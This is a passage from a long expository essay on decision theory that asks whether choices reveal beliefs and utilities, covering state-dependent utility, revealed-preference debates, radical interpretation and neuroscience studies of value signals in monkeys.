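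A structural realist also does not count the state-dependent package as equivalent. When the notation for length changes, 2 metres always becomes 100. In the state-dependent package, the large grove's utility of 10 becomes 16 if there is a no-storm state and 4 if there is a storm, so no single conversion rule can produce both numbers. For a structural realist, this package therefore describes a gardener with different beliefs and desires who would make exactly the same choices. That is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to infer her beliefs and desires from her choices.

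### Beliefs and utilities that choices cannot separate

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a situation where such a difference could easily arise. A woman's husband is ill, and an observer wants to infer from her bets how likely she thinks he is to recover. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 if he recovers and winning $100 if he doesn't. If money would be worth the same to her in either case, her credence in his recovery must be 0.5. But she may depend on his income and need the money four times as much if he doesn't recover. Her credence would then be 0.8.

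The observer turns the first reading into the second by dividing the old credence in each state by the new one and multiplying her utilities in that state by the result. The multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if he recovers and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if he doesn't. If her utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 6 and 10 on the first reading, then on the second they are 0, 3.75 and 6.25 if he recovers, and 0, 15 and 25 if he doesn't.

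| Offer | Credences (0.5, 0.5) | Credences (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if he recovers | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| $100 if he does not | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| $50 either way | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |

The two readings agree about every possible offer because expected utility depends only on credence multiplied by utility in each state, and these products are the same in both readings. The observer could adjust the utilities to fit any other credences, as long as neither is zero. In the paper, the wife's actual credence in recovery is 10 per cent, which only she knows. This credence also fits the bets in the table if money would be worth nine times as much to her with her husband alive. The observer could not work out her actual credence from more bets of the same kind.

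*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Jean Baccelli, 2019) explains why Savage's theorem does not rule this out, even though the theorem derives a single probability for every event. Savage's axioms exclude some forms of state-dependence, such as preferring an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun. But the wife prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers, and the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. Her preferences therefore satisfy the axioms on either reading. Savage's probability is unique only among descriptions that give each outcome the same utility in every state, and her choices do not show that such a description is correct.

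Ramsey's method has the same weakness, because he took equal willingness to bet for and against an event, like the wife's about recovery, as the sign of a credence of one half. He did require that the person not care about the event in itself, but Baccelli argues that this requirement is useful mainly because it assumes away state-dependence.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) points out that everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms could be assigned the same credences, for example equal ones in all states, with differences in utility accounting for all their differences in behaviour. Behaviour doesn't even settle whether someone's credence is zero. If someone would give up nothing for a prize payable only after a comet destroys the Earth, she may think such a collision impossible, or she may not care about prizes after the Earth has gone.

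The damage to utility is smaller. In the wife's case, the utility gap between $0 and $50 is 1.5 times the gap between $50 and $100 in each state, on both readings. Baccelli notes that most decision theorists ask no more than this of a measure of utility, so in this limited sense her choices reveal her utilities much better than her beliefs. (The exception is states that have zero credence on the first reading, where her choices reveal nothing about her utilities.) But comparisons between states fail the test of meaningfulness once state-dependent utilities are allowed, so her bets cannot show whether $100 would matter more to her if her husband lived or if he died.

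### Grounds for preferring one description

One reply is that the observer should choose the simpler description, with one utility function for all states, as economists usually do. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, regards this as a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for choice. A constructivist can accept that, because on that view there is no further fact about the wife's credence about which the convention could be wrong. A realist needs some reason to think that the simpler description is also true.

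Simplicity may not even select a single description. Baccelli illustrates this with an example based on work by the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose a trader thinks that next month a euro will be worth either one dollar or two. She values every extra dollar equally, and is indifferent between $100 in the first case and $100 in the second. An observer who bets with her in dollars, and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, infers credences of 1/2 and 1/2. A second observer, who bets with her in euros, finds her indifferent between €100 in the first case and €50 in the second, assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both, and infers 1/3 and 2/3. Each observer has used a single utility function for all states. Knowing which currency she spends at home would help, but neither observer can learn that from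 the bets.

The realist can use such facts in an inference to the best explanation. If a doctor has told the wife that four in five patients recover, and her husband earns most of the family's income, then a credence of 0.8 explains her bets better than a credence of 0.5, which would mean she had ignored the doctor. Elliott's realism allows this inference, since he takes credences to have a normal role in relation to both evidence and behaviour. The best explanation will not always be the state-independent one. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* notes that psychologists often explain political polarisation by motivated reasoning or by favouritism towards one's own group. On these theories, people care which state is true, regardless of any money they have staked on it.

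This seems the strongest reply for realism, but it no longer infers beliefs from choices alone, because the doctor's prognosis is not one of the wife's choices. An earlier version of the same paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), says that choices over acts can show whether any state-independent utility function fits someone's preferences, but that other data are needed to find out whether it is the function the person actually has.

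An observer could also ask the wife what she thinks. Karni and David Schmeidler have studied how to combine choices with verbal reports, and Robert Nau has argued that an agent's true probabilities make sense only if they are not defined by her choices and she reports them in words. The wife might overstate her husband's chances, to the observer or to herself. Economists in the revealed preference tradition exclude such reports.

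Some theorists look instead for choices that affect which state occurs. Suppose a householder can make a burst pipe less likely, at no trouble to herself, by turning off the water before a holiday. If her insurance would leave her worse off after a burst, she turns the water off. If a burst would leave her better off, she has no wish to prevent it. At some payout in between, she doesn't care whether the risk goes up or down, so a burst pipe with that payout has the same utility for her as an intact pipe. Ordinary bets could not provide this comparison between states. A second comparison, with different sums of money, would put her utilities in the two states on a common scale, and an observer could then infer her credences from her bets.

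Economists call this kind of influence over events moral hazard. Jacques Drèze explored it as early as 1961, and he and Aldo Rustichini claimed in 2004 that nothing else could separate credences from state-dependent utilities. But the method assumes that acts can change the probabilities of the states without changing the utilities of the outcomes. Baccelli shows that if an act can change both, the two changes can cancel out, and the person's choices then look just like those of someone whose acts change neither.

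In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli held that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices. But by 2019 he argued that, under certain assumptions, choices can reveal beliefs even when the chooser has no influence over events, and that the problem is less severe for people who do not maximise expected utility. He added that this makes the problem more complex, and no less embarrassing for those who want to infer beliefs from behaviour. Most proposed solutions need unusual kinds of choice data, and according to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), none had become standard, largely because such data are complex and cumbersome.

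## Does utility explain choices or only summarise them?

At a fair, an organiser puts a watch into one of two boxes and closes both. A contestant may take one box home. She saw the organiser carry the watch towards the left-hand box, so her credence that it is there is 0.9, and she takes that box. It is empty, because the organiser put the watch in the right-hand box after she looked away. If the watch has a utility of 1 for her and an empty box has 0, then when she chose, the left-hand box had an expected utility of 0.9 and the right-hand box had 0.1.

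Most people would explain her choice by saying that she wanted the watch and thought it was on the left. It is less clear whether the 0.9 measures something in her mind that led her to take the left-hand box or is just a way of recording that she favoured it.

### Two disputes about one choice

Mentalists think a preference is a state of mind, such as a judgement or a desire, that can cause a choice. Behaviourists think it is only a pattern of choice. For them, the contestant prefers the left-hand box if she takes it, or would take it, when she could have either.

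A separate dispute is about whether utility or preference comes first. Realists about utility think it is a psychological quantity that helps produce preferences. Constructivists think that people simply have preferences, and that theorists then construct utilities to describe them.

It is easy to run the two disputes together. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which credences and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. But someone can think that utilities merely represent preferences and also think that preferences are states of mind. All four combinations are consistent:

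| | Utility helps to produce preferences | Utility only describes preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences are states of mind** | The strength of her desire for the watch, together with her credence, makes her favour the left-hand box | She judges the left-hand box to be the better bet, and 0.9 describes where it stands in her ranking |
| **Preferences are patterns of choice** | The strength of her desire, together with her credence, makes her take the left-hand box, and "she prefers it" means that she takes it | She takes the left-hand box, and both "she prefers it" and 0.9 describe this |

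The top right-hand position is a natural one. The contestant may have thought only that she would win the same watch from either box and that it was more likely to be in the left one. This would explain her choice without any quantity of utility. An observer could arrive at 0.9 only by asking her to make further comparisons, for example with lotteries for the same watch.

### Preferences before utilities

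In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against saying that someone prefers one lottery to another because its utility is higher. The economist Ken Binmore later called this mistake the causal utility fallacy. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the person's preferences come first, and the theorist gives the higher number to whichever lottery she prefers. Similarly, a football team has more points in the league table because it wins more matches.

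Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, explains the difference by separating two theories that people often treat as one. In Bernoulli's theory, the contestant starts from the utility each possible result would give her, calculates the expected utility of each box, and takes the box with the higher figure. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's, she ranks the two boxes and takes the one she ranks higher, and the utility function they derive plays no part in her decision. (Both theories assume known probabilities, so here her credences stand in for them.)

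The two kinds of utility can also have different values. Suppose someone would get 60 per cent as much satisfaction from £50 as from £100, but enjoys risk and would rather have an even chance of £100 or nothing than £50 for certain. If both scales run from 0 for £0 to 1 for £100, £50 gives her a satisfaction of 0.6 but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility below 0.5. The second £50 therefore adds more than the first to her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but less to her satisfaction.

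Luce and Raiffa's warning therefore applies to utilities constructed from preferences. If the contestant really did go through Bernoulli's steps, then she favoured the left-hand box because its expected utility was higher, provided "utility" means the quantity she began with. The football table is reasonable evidence of how good a team is, and being good does win matches. A realist about utility thinks that constructed utilities are evidence of a psychological quantity in the same way. The warning leaves open whether such a quantity exists, but constructing a utility function isn't enough to show that it does.

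Other constructivists have argued that economists have no need to find out. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed only that, in certain kinds of decision, people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They held that this claim could be valid whatever people say about their own calculations, and whether or not psychologists find any sign of them. A theory of this kind, called an as-if model, can still be wrong about the contestant. If she always goes left for luck, a model that gives her a credence of 0.9 fits her first choice, but it will wrongly predict that she goes right when she sees the organiser put the next watch there. An as-if modeller would count only that failed prediction against the model.

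The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a working paper that they published in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
- Two theories that have the same implications for choice are equivalent.
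- An economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

*On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (Moscati, 2021) reports that Gul and Pesendorfer treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and that for them, preferring x to y means that one would choose x over y. By this definition, the contestant prefers the left-hand box, and the reason for her preference is not a question for economists.

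If "choice" and "utility maximisation" are synonyms, saying that she maximised utility doesn't explain her choice. Geoffrey Hodgson makes this objection to utility maximisation in general, which he considers unfalsifiable and unable to explain behaviour causally. He is right about a single choice, since some utility function will fit whatever she does. But a list of choices can violate Afriat's condition, so the claim that one utility function fits them all is falsifiable. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept that utility doesn't explain why she took the box, because they don't use it for that purpose.

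### What a choice reveals depends on belief

The example is a problem for their definition, however. Suppose an economist records the contestant's choices by what was in the boxes. She chose an empty box over a watch, so she apparently prefers an empty box. Someone then tells her where the watch is and lets her choose again. She takes the box with the watch, so now she apparently prefers the watch. Her choices violate even Samuelson's simple consistency condition, although she wanted the watch all along and only her belief changed.

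The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that choices reveal preferences only if one already knows the chooser's beliefs. His chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats preferences as subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. Guala's *Preferences* (2019) illustrates the problem with two men who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent goes because he likes it best, and Tony goes because he thinks the one he prefers is closed. Similarly, a second contestant at the fair might see where the watch really went and take the left-hand box to leave the watch for his daughter, who plays next. He would be making the same choice as the first contestant, who was trying to get the watch.

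Guala is a little too quick to conclude that the behaviourist is caught in a circle, needing people's beliefs to infer their preferences and their preferences to infer their beliefs. Ramsey and Savage showed how to infer both at once from a large enough set of preferences, so further choices between bets could tell the two contestants apart. But their methods assume that a prize is worth the same to someone in every state, which bets can't confirm, as the case of the wife with the sick husband showed. An experimenter would also have to assume that the contestants understood the bets, which is another assumption about their beliefs.

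Johanna Thoma defends a behavioural reading of preference but accepts part of Hausman's point. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she grants that a modeller has to describe people's options in a way that fits what they believe about them. Otherwise any change of mind about the facts will look like inconsistency. Described this way, the contestant's options were "the box that probably has the watch in it" and "the box that probably doesn't", and her two choices are consistent. Thoma regards this as a small concession, since preference is still choice between options, as long as they are described in this way. But it means that an economist can't describe what the contestant chose without saying something about her mind. It remains disputed whether her preference is also a state of mind.

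People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. The contestant would have preferred the organiser to put the watch on the left, but that was not up to her. Moscati's 2021 survey reports that Ran Spiegler, Andrew Caplin and others have found many such preferences in economic models, including a model of temptation that Gul and Pesendorfer themselves published in 2001. Game theorists rely on them too, because the result of a game depends on what the other players do. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

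### Unobservable states in economics and physics

Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists mostly find things like broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could therefore use only evidence from choices and still hold that the choices are evidence of something else. Dietrich and List call the restriction on evidence the epistemological thesis of revealed preference. They distinguish it from the ontological thesis, which is that economists have no reason to believe in anything beyond the choices themselves. They dispute the epistemological thesis because the evidence available to a science tends to grow as its instruments improve.

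Their argument against the ontological thesis has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions include things that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories require is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Physicists accept electrons for this reason, although nobody can see one directly, and Dietrich and List conclude that economists should accept preferences and beliefs too. They count both as mental states because of what each one does. The contestant's belief represents the watch as being on the left, and her preference motivates her to reach for it.

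The difference matters when several explanations fit the same choices. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, might want the host's approval, or might prefer not to be seen taking the largest apple. These explanations predict different answers if someone asks the guest about the choice, and perhaps different behaviour when nobody is looking. Dietrich and List take this as a reason to think that one explanation can be right and the others wrong, even if they all fit every choice so far.

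In his survey, Moscati objects that economists do not have a single best theory. Herbert Simon, Gerd Gigerenzer and others explain decisions by simple rules, without preferences. The contestant might have followed the rule "take the box you last saw the watch near". If theories with preferences and theories with rules are both among the best available, Dietrich and List's second premise implies that we should believe in preferences and also believe that there are only rules. But their conclusion is provisional, and they would look for further evidence to decide between the theories. One could move the watch several times, or raise the penalty for a wrong choice, and see whether she sticks to the rule.

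Guala instead finds it hard to see why economists have argued for so long over whether preferences are mental, if calling them mental only means that they motivate action. Behavioural economists want to bring the theories and methods of psychology into economics, and their opponents want to keep them out. An economist can accept Dietrich and List's definition of "mental" and take either side of that dispute.

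Dietrich and List's argument also supports mentalism about preference more than realism about utility. They include utility functions among the things that play a mental role in economic theories. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the utility function from a ranking of lotteries. Someone who believes that the ranking is in the contestant's mind can therefore accept the theory without believing in a further quantity that produces the ranking. Dietrich and List also note that most economists would say there is no fact about which of the many equivalent utility functions is the right one. So one can accept their whole argument and still hold that utility only describes preferences.

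Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against the idea that representation theorems alone establish what credences and utilities are. A theorem may show that we can represent someone as maximising expected utility with certain credences and utilities without showing that she has them, just as we could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk without making it one.

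To separate the two, they imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and knows how, but still prefers to do what will keep her safe. The theorem would assign him the credences and utilities he had before. Similarly, a blow to the head might leave the contestant believing that the watch was on the right but still preferring the left-hand box, and her choices would still yield a credence of 0.9.

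Many people will object that nobody could be in such a state, because what someone believes and wants must affect what they do. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption. If it is empirical, the evidence is against it. People often violate the theorems' conditions, and they give in to temptation when they know better. Beliefs and desires are also connected to much besides preference, such as fear, memory and perception. Plenty of people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. If the assumption is true by definition, Meacham and Weisberg think the result is uninteresting, because it no longer tells us about what we ordinarily call belief and desire.

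Credences and utilities may still be real. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating them as theoretical notions based on everyday talk of confidence and desire, and letting psychologists find out what they are and whether they exist at all. Their argument counts against the view that a theorem could settle these questions. Zynda's and Elliott's alternative formulas raise a related difficulty because they fit the same preferences with different numbers.

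### Summaries of preference with a mind behind them

Several philosophers accept that minds explain choices but doubt that decision theorists are describing those minds. Okasha thinks the right interpretation of utility depends on what the theory is for. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose.

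One reason to agree with him is that it is hard to justify maximising expected utility if utility is a psychological quantity. If the contestant desires each possible prize with a definite strength, it isn't obvious why she should care about the average of these strengths rather than, say, make sure of avoiding the worst result. This problem disappears if utility only describes her preferences. To maximise expected utility is then just to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, so we need only defend the axioms. On this reading, taking the empty box was irrational only if it didn't fit with her other preferences. But Meacham and Weisberg think that this defence of the rule also fails. Even if we should be able to represent her preferences as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities, it doesn't follow that she should maximise it for the ones she really has.

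Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on belief. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and we can know this without knowing much about how glass breaks. The contestant is disposed to take whichever box she thinks has the watch in it. This disposition explains why she went left at first and would go right once she knew the truth, so it is more than a record of one choice. But Guala doesn't identify it with a particular psychological state, because different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. In people the mechanism is mainly psychological, but economists also apply the theory of choice to committees and other organisations.

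Guala's main example is circular preferences. Suppose three committee members rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In majority votes, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although none of its members has circular preferences. A single person might have the same circular preferences because she compares each pair of options on a different feature. Guala suggests that "preference" is an abstract term, like "force" in physics, that covers both cases. Psychologists can then explain why a particular person has her preferences.

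Thoma's argument addresses people who want the ordinary kind of explanation, in which a belief and a desire together give someone's reason for acting. When we say that the contestant wanted the watch, we leave out almost everything else about her situation. Decision theorists can't, because they must include in each outcome everything that matters to her. She might be choosing between "a watch, won in front of my husband, with a child still waiting to play" and a similarly detailed alternative. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to each such pair, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons.

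Thoma therefore treats these detailed preferences as descriptions of choice, and uses patterns in them to infer the broader desires that explain what people do. If the contestant goes wherever she thinks the watch is, but leaves both boxes alone when a child is waiting, we can infer that she wants the watch and cares more about the child. Economists can also use the theory when they know little about how a chooser's mind works, and they have applied it successfully to rats and pigeons. On Thoma's view, the contestant's belief and desire explain her choice, but the numbers in the decision model do not measure them.

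Thoma (2023) reports in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman has responded to such criticisms by conceding that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. This defence is reasonable if people have roughly the attitudes the theory describes, much as a physicist can treat a planet as a perfect sphere. It is less convincing if most of the detailed attitudes don't exist. In his survey, Moscati agrees with Thoma about the benefits of leaving psychology out, but objects that she doesn't discuss the drawbacks. When people systematically violate a theory of choice, economists may need to know how those people decide in order to improve the theory.

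Moscati calls his later position "as-if mentalism". He keeps beliefs, preferences and other psychological terms in decision theory because theorists use them to explain choices, but he doesn't claim that they refer to anything real. He takes this view even of models whose supporters say they describe real mental processes. In one such model, cumulative prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point and replace each probability with a decision weight. If the weight were the square of the probability, a chance of 0.5 would count as 0.25. Moscati argues that the calculations in such models, and even in models built on simple rules, are too demanding for people to carry out consciously or unconsciously.

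This is a good reason to doubt that the contestant multiplied anything by 0.9, but a weaker reason to doubt that she wanted the watch. Moscati says his main concern is the whole procedure in each model, not its separate parts. The procedure could be fictional even if the belief and the desire are real.

### Could someone deduce her mind from her behaviour?

If beliefs and desires are real, what makes it true that someone has them? David Lewis and Donald Davidson approached this question by imagining a radical interpreter, who knows every physical fact about the contestant, including how she would behave in any situation, but not what she believes or wants, or what her words mean. If the interpreter could deduce her beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts, that would show how those facts determine the facts about her mind.

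Both philosophers relied on a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. The interpreter would first work out the contestant's preferences from her behaviour, and then use the theorem to deduce her credences and utilities. Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) that every existing theorem of this kind either leaves several interpretations open, requires preferences that no ordinary person has, or needs information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

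Jeffrey's theory leaves too many interpretations open. Jeffrey gave both credences and utilities to propositions, and a person's preferences between propositions determine only credence multiplied by utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use two propositions about snow and a successful career. The numbers here are one way to fill in their example:

| Proposition | First interpretation (credence × utility) | Second interpretation (credence × utility) |
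|---|---|---|
| It will snow in London and I will have a successful career | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| It will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career | 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 |

The second interpretation multiplies each proposition's credence by 1 plus half its utility, and divides its utility by the same number. The new credences still obey the laws of probability, because a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0 on Jeffrey's scale. Every utility must be above −2 for the new credences to be positive. Both interpretations give the person the same preferences, including her preference for the London proposition. But she thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely on the first interpretation, and the London one on the second. If she has a definite opinion about which is more likely, the interpreter can't discover it from her preferences.

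Savage's theorem does yield a single set of credences, but it relies on constant acts, which bring about the same outcome in every state. In 2018 Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two such acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many. Someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need preferences about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite does so or humanity survives another 200,000 years. It is implausible that having beliefs or desires requires such preferences.

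They add that Savage's theorem also needs information that the interpreter doesn't have. The theorist lists the acts and outcomes, but the person may not think of her options that way. The same difficulty arose with the boxes, where the interpreter knows that the contestant reached for the left-hand box and that it was empty, but needs to know that she thought it probably held a watch.

Other versions of the theory avoid Jeffrey's problem by adding information. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in, but the interpreter was supposed to deduce such facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Offering her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer would not show which conditional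 she prefers.

How much the trilemma matters depends on whether there was a further fact to find. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there was. Davidson said that some differences between interpretations are no deeper than the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and a constructivist about credence and utility could say the same about the two sets of numbers in the table. This is harder to accept for the contestant's belief about the watch, because that belief explains why she opened the box so confidently and was surprised to find it empty.

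Lewis thought that if the interpreter's principles left too much open, we had not yet found them all. One principle he proposed was that the interpreter should give people beliefs that are reasonable given their evidence. The contestant saw the organiser carry the watch to the left, so the interpreter should conclude that she thought it was there. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter would first have to know what she took her evidence to be, and how likely she already thought the watch was to be on the left given that evidence. The physical facts include the light that reached her eyes, but the interpreter would still have to work out that she had recognised the watch and taken the organiser's direction as a sign of where it would end up.

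## Is there a quantity inside the chooser that utility measures?

Neuroscientists have far fewer facts than the radical interpreter, but they do have recordings from inside the head. If realists are right that utility helps produce preferences, something in the brain should vary with utility.

A realist would look for an internal variable with three properties:

- It tracks value across different goods, so that two options a chooser finds equally good give it the same level.
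- It predicts choices that nobody used to identify it.
- Altering it changes what the chooser does, and in the direction the theory predicts.

The third property matters most in the dispute with constructivists. A shopper may walk faster towards the things she likes best, but her pace doesn't make her prefer them. Brain activity could likewise be correlated with utility without causing preferences.

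### Neurons that respond to the value of juice

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes. In the standard experiment, a monkey sees offers of two juices on a screen and picks one by moving its eyes. The experimenters vary the amounts to find how much of one juice the monkey will trade for the other. Suppose the monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. A neuron that responds to value should then be equally active for both, although the flavours and amounts differ.

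*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons that such experiments have found. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one particular juice on offer, "chosen juice" cells to which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells to how much the chosen offer is worth. The responses to value do not depend on which side of the screen an offer appears on, so they are not just preparation for an eye movement. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) concluded in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that many studies had confirmed and extended the basic finding.

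An offer value cell for grape juice is weak evidence, because a larger amount of juice is also more valuable and the cell could be tracking either. The chosen value cells are better evidence, since their activity fits the exchange rate between two juices. Another way to separate value from amount is to let the animal drink until it tires of one reward. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, did this with monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys drank, their choices showed that some rewards had lost more value than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons followed these changes.

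In people, brain imaging suggests something similar for a much wider range of goods. According to the review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the same regions respond to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, and one part tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. But each point in a brain image averages over many neurons, so a region that appears to respond to both money and faces could contain separate groups of cells for each, with separate scales.

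### A utility curve in dopamine neurons

The juice experiments measure how much one good is worth in terms of another, but they do not show whether the second drop of juice adds as much utility as the first. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, tested this in two monkeys with a version of the standard gamble.

The experimenters set the utility of 0.1 ml of juice at 0 and of 1.2 ml at 1, and offered a gamble with an even chance of either. On one day a monkey was indifferent between this gamble and 0.76 ml for certain, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. They then offered a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and one between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.75. Further gambles filled in the curve, which was steepest in the middle for both monkeys. The monkeys took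 risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were large.

Stauffer and colleagues then used the curve to predict how much guaranteed juice the monkeys would accept in place of each of 12 new gambles. The predictions were good, and they were better than guesses based on the average amount of juice, because the curvature helped explain the choices.

So far the curve is only a successful utility function. The next step was to look for the same curve in 83 midbrain dopamine neurons. These cells respond to prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This time the monkeys made no choices. They saw a cue for one of three gambles and received one of its two amounts. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 ml above that gamble's average.

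| Gamble, with equal chances | Surprise if the larger amount comes | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The last column gives the response relative to baseline activity, as a standardised effect size. The response was roughly twice as large where an extra drop added most utility. If the neurons registered only the volume of juice, the three responses should have been about the same. The match with utility was much less clear when the smaller amount came. The responses of the whole group then did not vary significantly with the slope of the curve, perhaps because these neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down.

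This result helps decide between two utility scales that choices could not distinguish. The cellist's preferences fitted her original utilities, but they also fitted 10 to the power of those utilities, combined by a different formula. On the second scale, a small gain in original utility counts ten times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. If dopamine responses were proportional to gaps on that scale, the monkeys' neurons should have responded far more strongly to the surprise in the third gamble than to the one in the first. The two responses were nearly equal, which favours the original scale. This inference assumes that neurons respond in proportion to gaps in utility, which a constructivist could reject.

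The experiment leaves two gaps in the case for realism. First, it used one kind of juice, so it did not test whether the signal is common to different goods. Second, it did not test whether the signal affects choices, since the neurons responded after the juice arrived, in a task without choices. Stauffer and colleagues showed that the signals were sufficient to train a computer model to predict the expected utility of the gambles. This makes it plausible that the monkeys learnt from the signals, but the researchers did not alter the signals to see whether preferences changed.

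### Changing choices with an electric current

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, ran two intervention experiments on three monkeys in total. In the first, two juices were offered on a screen one after the other, and on about half the trials the experimenters passed a strong current (at least 100 microamps) through the orbitofrontal cortex. Current during the first offer made the monkeys favour the second (29 sessions). Current during the second offer made them favour the first and choose more erratically (25 sessions). Ballesta and colleagues interpret the effects of current during the second offer as interference with two processes, because the monkeys had to value that offer and compare it with the first at the same time.

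Disrupting a region can show that the region matters for choice, but not that its activity is a quantity of value. The second experiment therefore used a weaker current, 50 microamps, to try to raise values.

Ballesta and colleagues could not stimulate only the neurons for one juice to see whether the monkey chose it more often, because the neurons for the two juices are mixed together. They instead used the fact that offer value cells adapt to the range of values available. Suppose that grape offers vary in value from 0 to 10 during a session and apple offers from 0 to 4, and that both groups of cells fire at 0 to 20 spikes per second. An extra spike per second then stands for 0.5 units of value in a grape cell but only 0.2 in an apple cell. If the current adds two spikes per second to every cell nearby, it should raise the value of grape juice by 1 and of apple juice by 0.4, so the monkey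 should choose grape more often.

Over 97 sessions, the monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the larger range of values, and the shift tended to be greater when the ranges were further apart, with a moderate correlation of about 0.34 or higher. To check whether the flavours or the electrode's position were responsible, the experimenters ran 33 pairs of sessions in which they changed only the ranges, keeping the same two juices and leaving the electrode in place. The bias usually changed as predicted. It also persisted in sessions where the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, so they weren't just making their usual choice when the current confused them.

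This is the best evidence of the three for realism, because the prediction was specific and would be surprising if the activity were only a by-product of preference. But it assumes that the current reaches similar numbers of grape and apple cells, and that their adaptation works as the model describes. The experimenters also inferred the rise in value from the choices and slightly faster responses, rather than measuring it separately.

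### Hayden and Niv's case against value signals

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that brains normally compute value, which they define as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale common to all goods and independent of the alternatives. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), they accept that brains may sometimes compute such numbers, but deny that this is the main way people and animals choose.

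One argument against such a quantity is that choosing does not require it. A flat-hunter could give every flat an overall score, or could choose the cheapest and compare sizes only if two rents are about the same. Some rules of this second kind predict well-known oddities of human choice, including the preferences in Allais's lotteries, without computing a value. In experiments where people uncover information about their options piece by piece, they tend to compare the options one feature at a time instead of adding up everything about one option before moving to the next.

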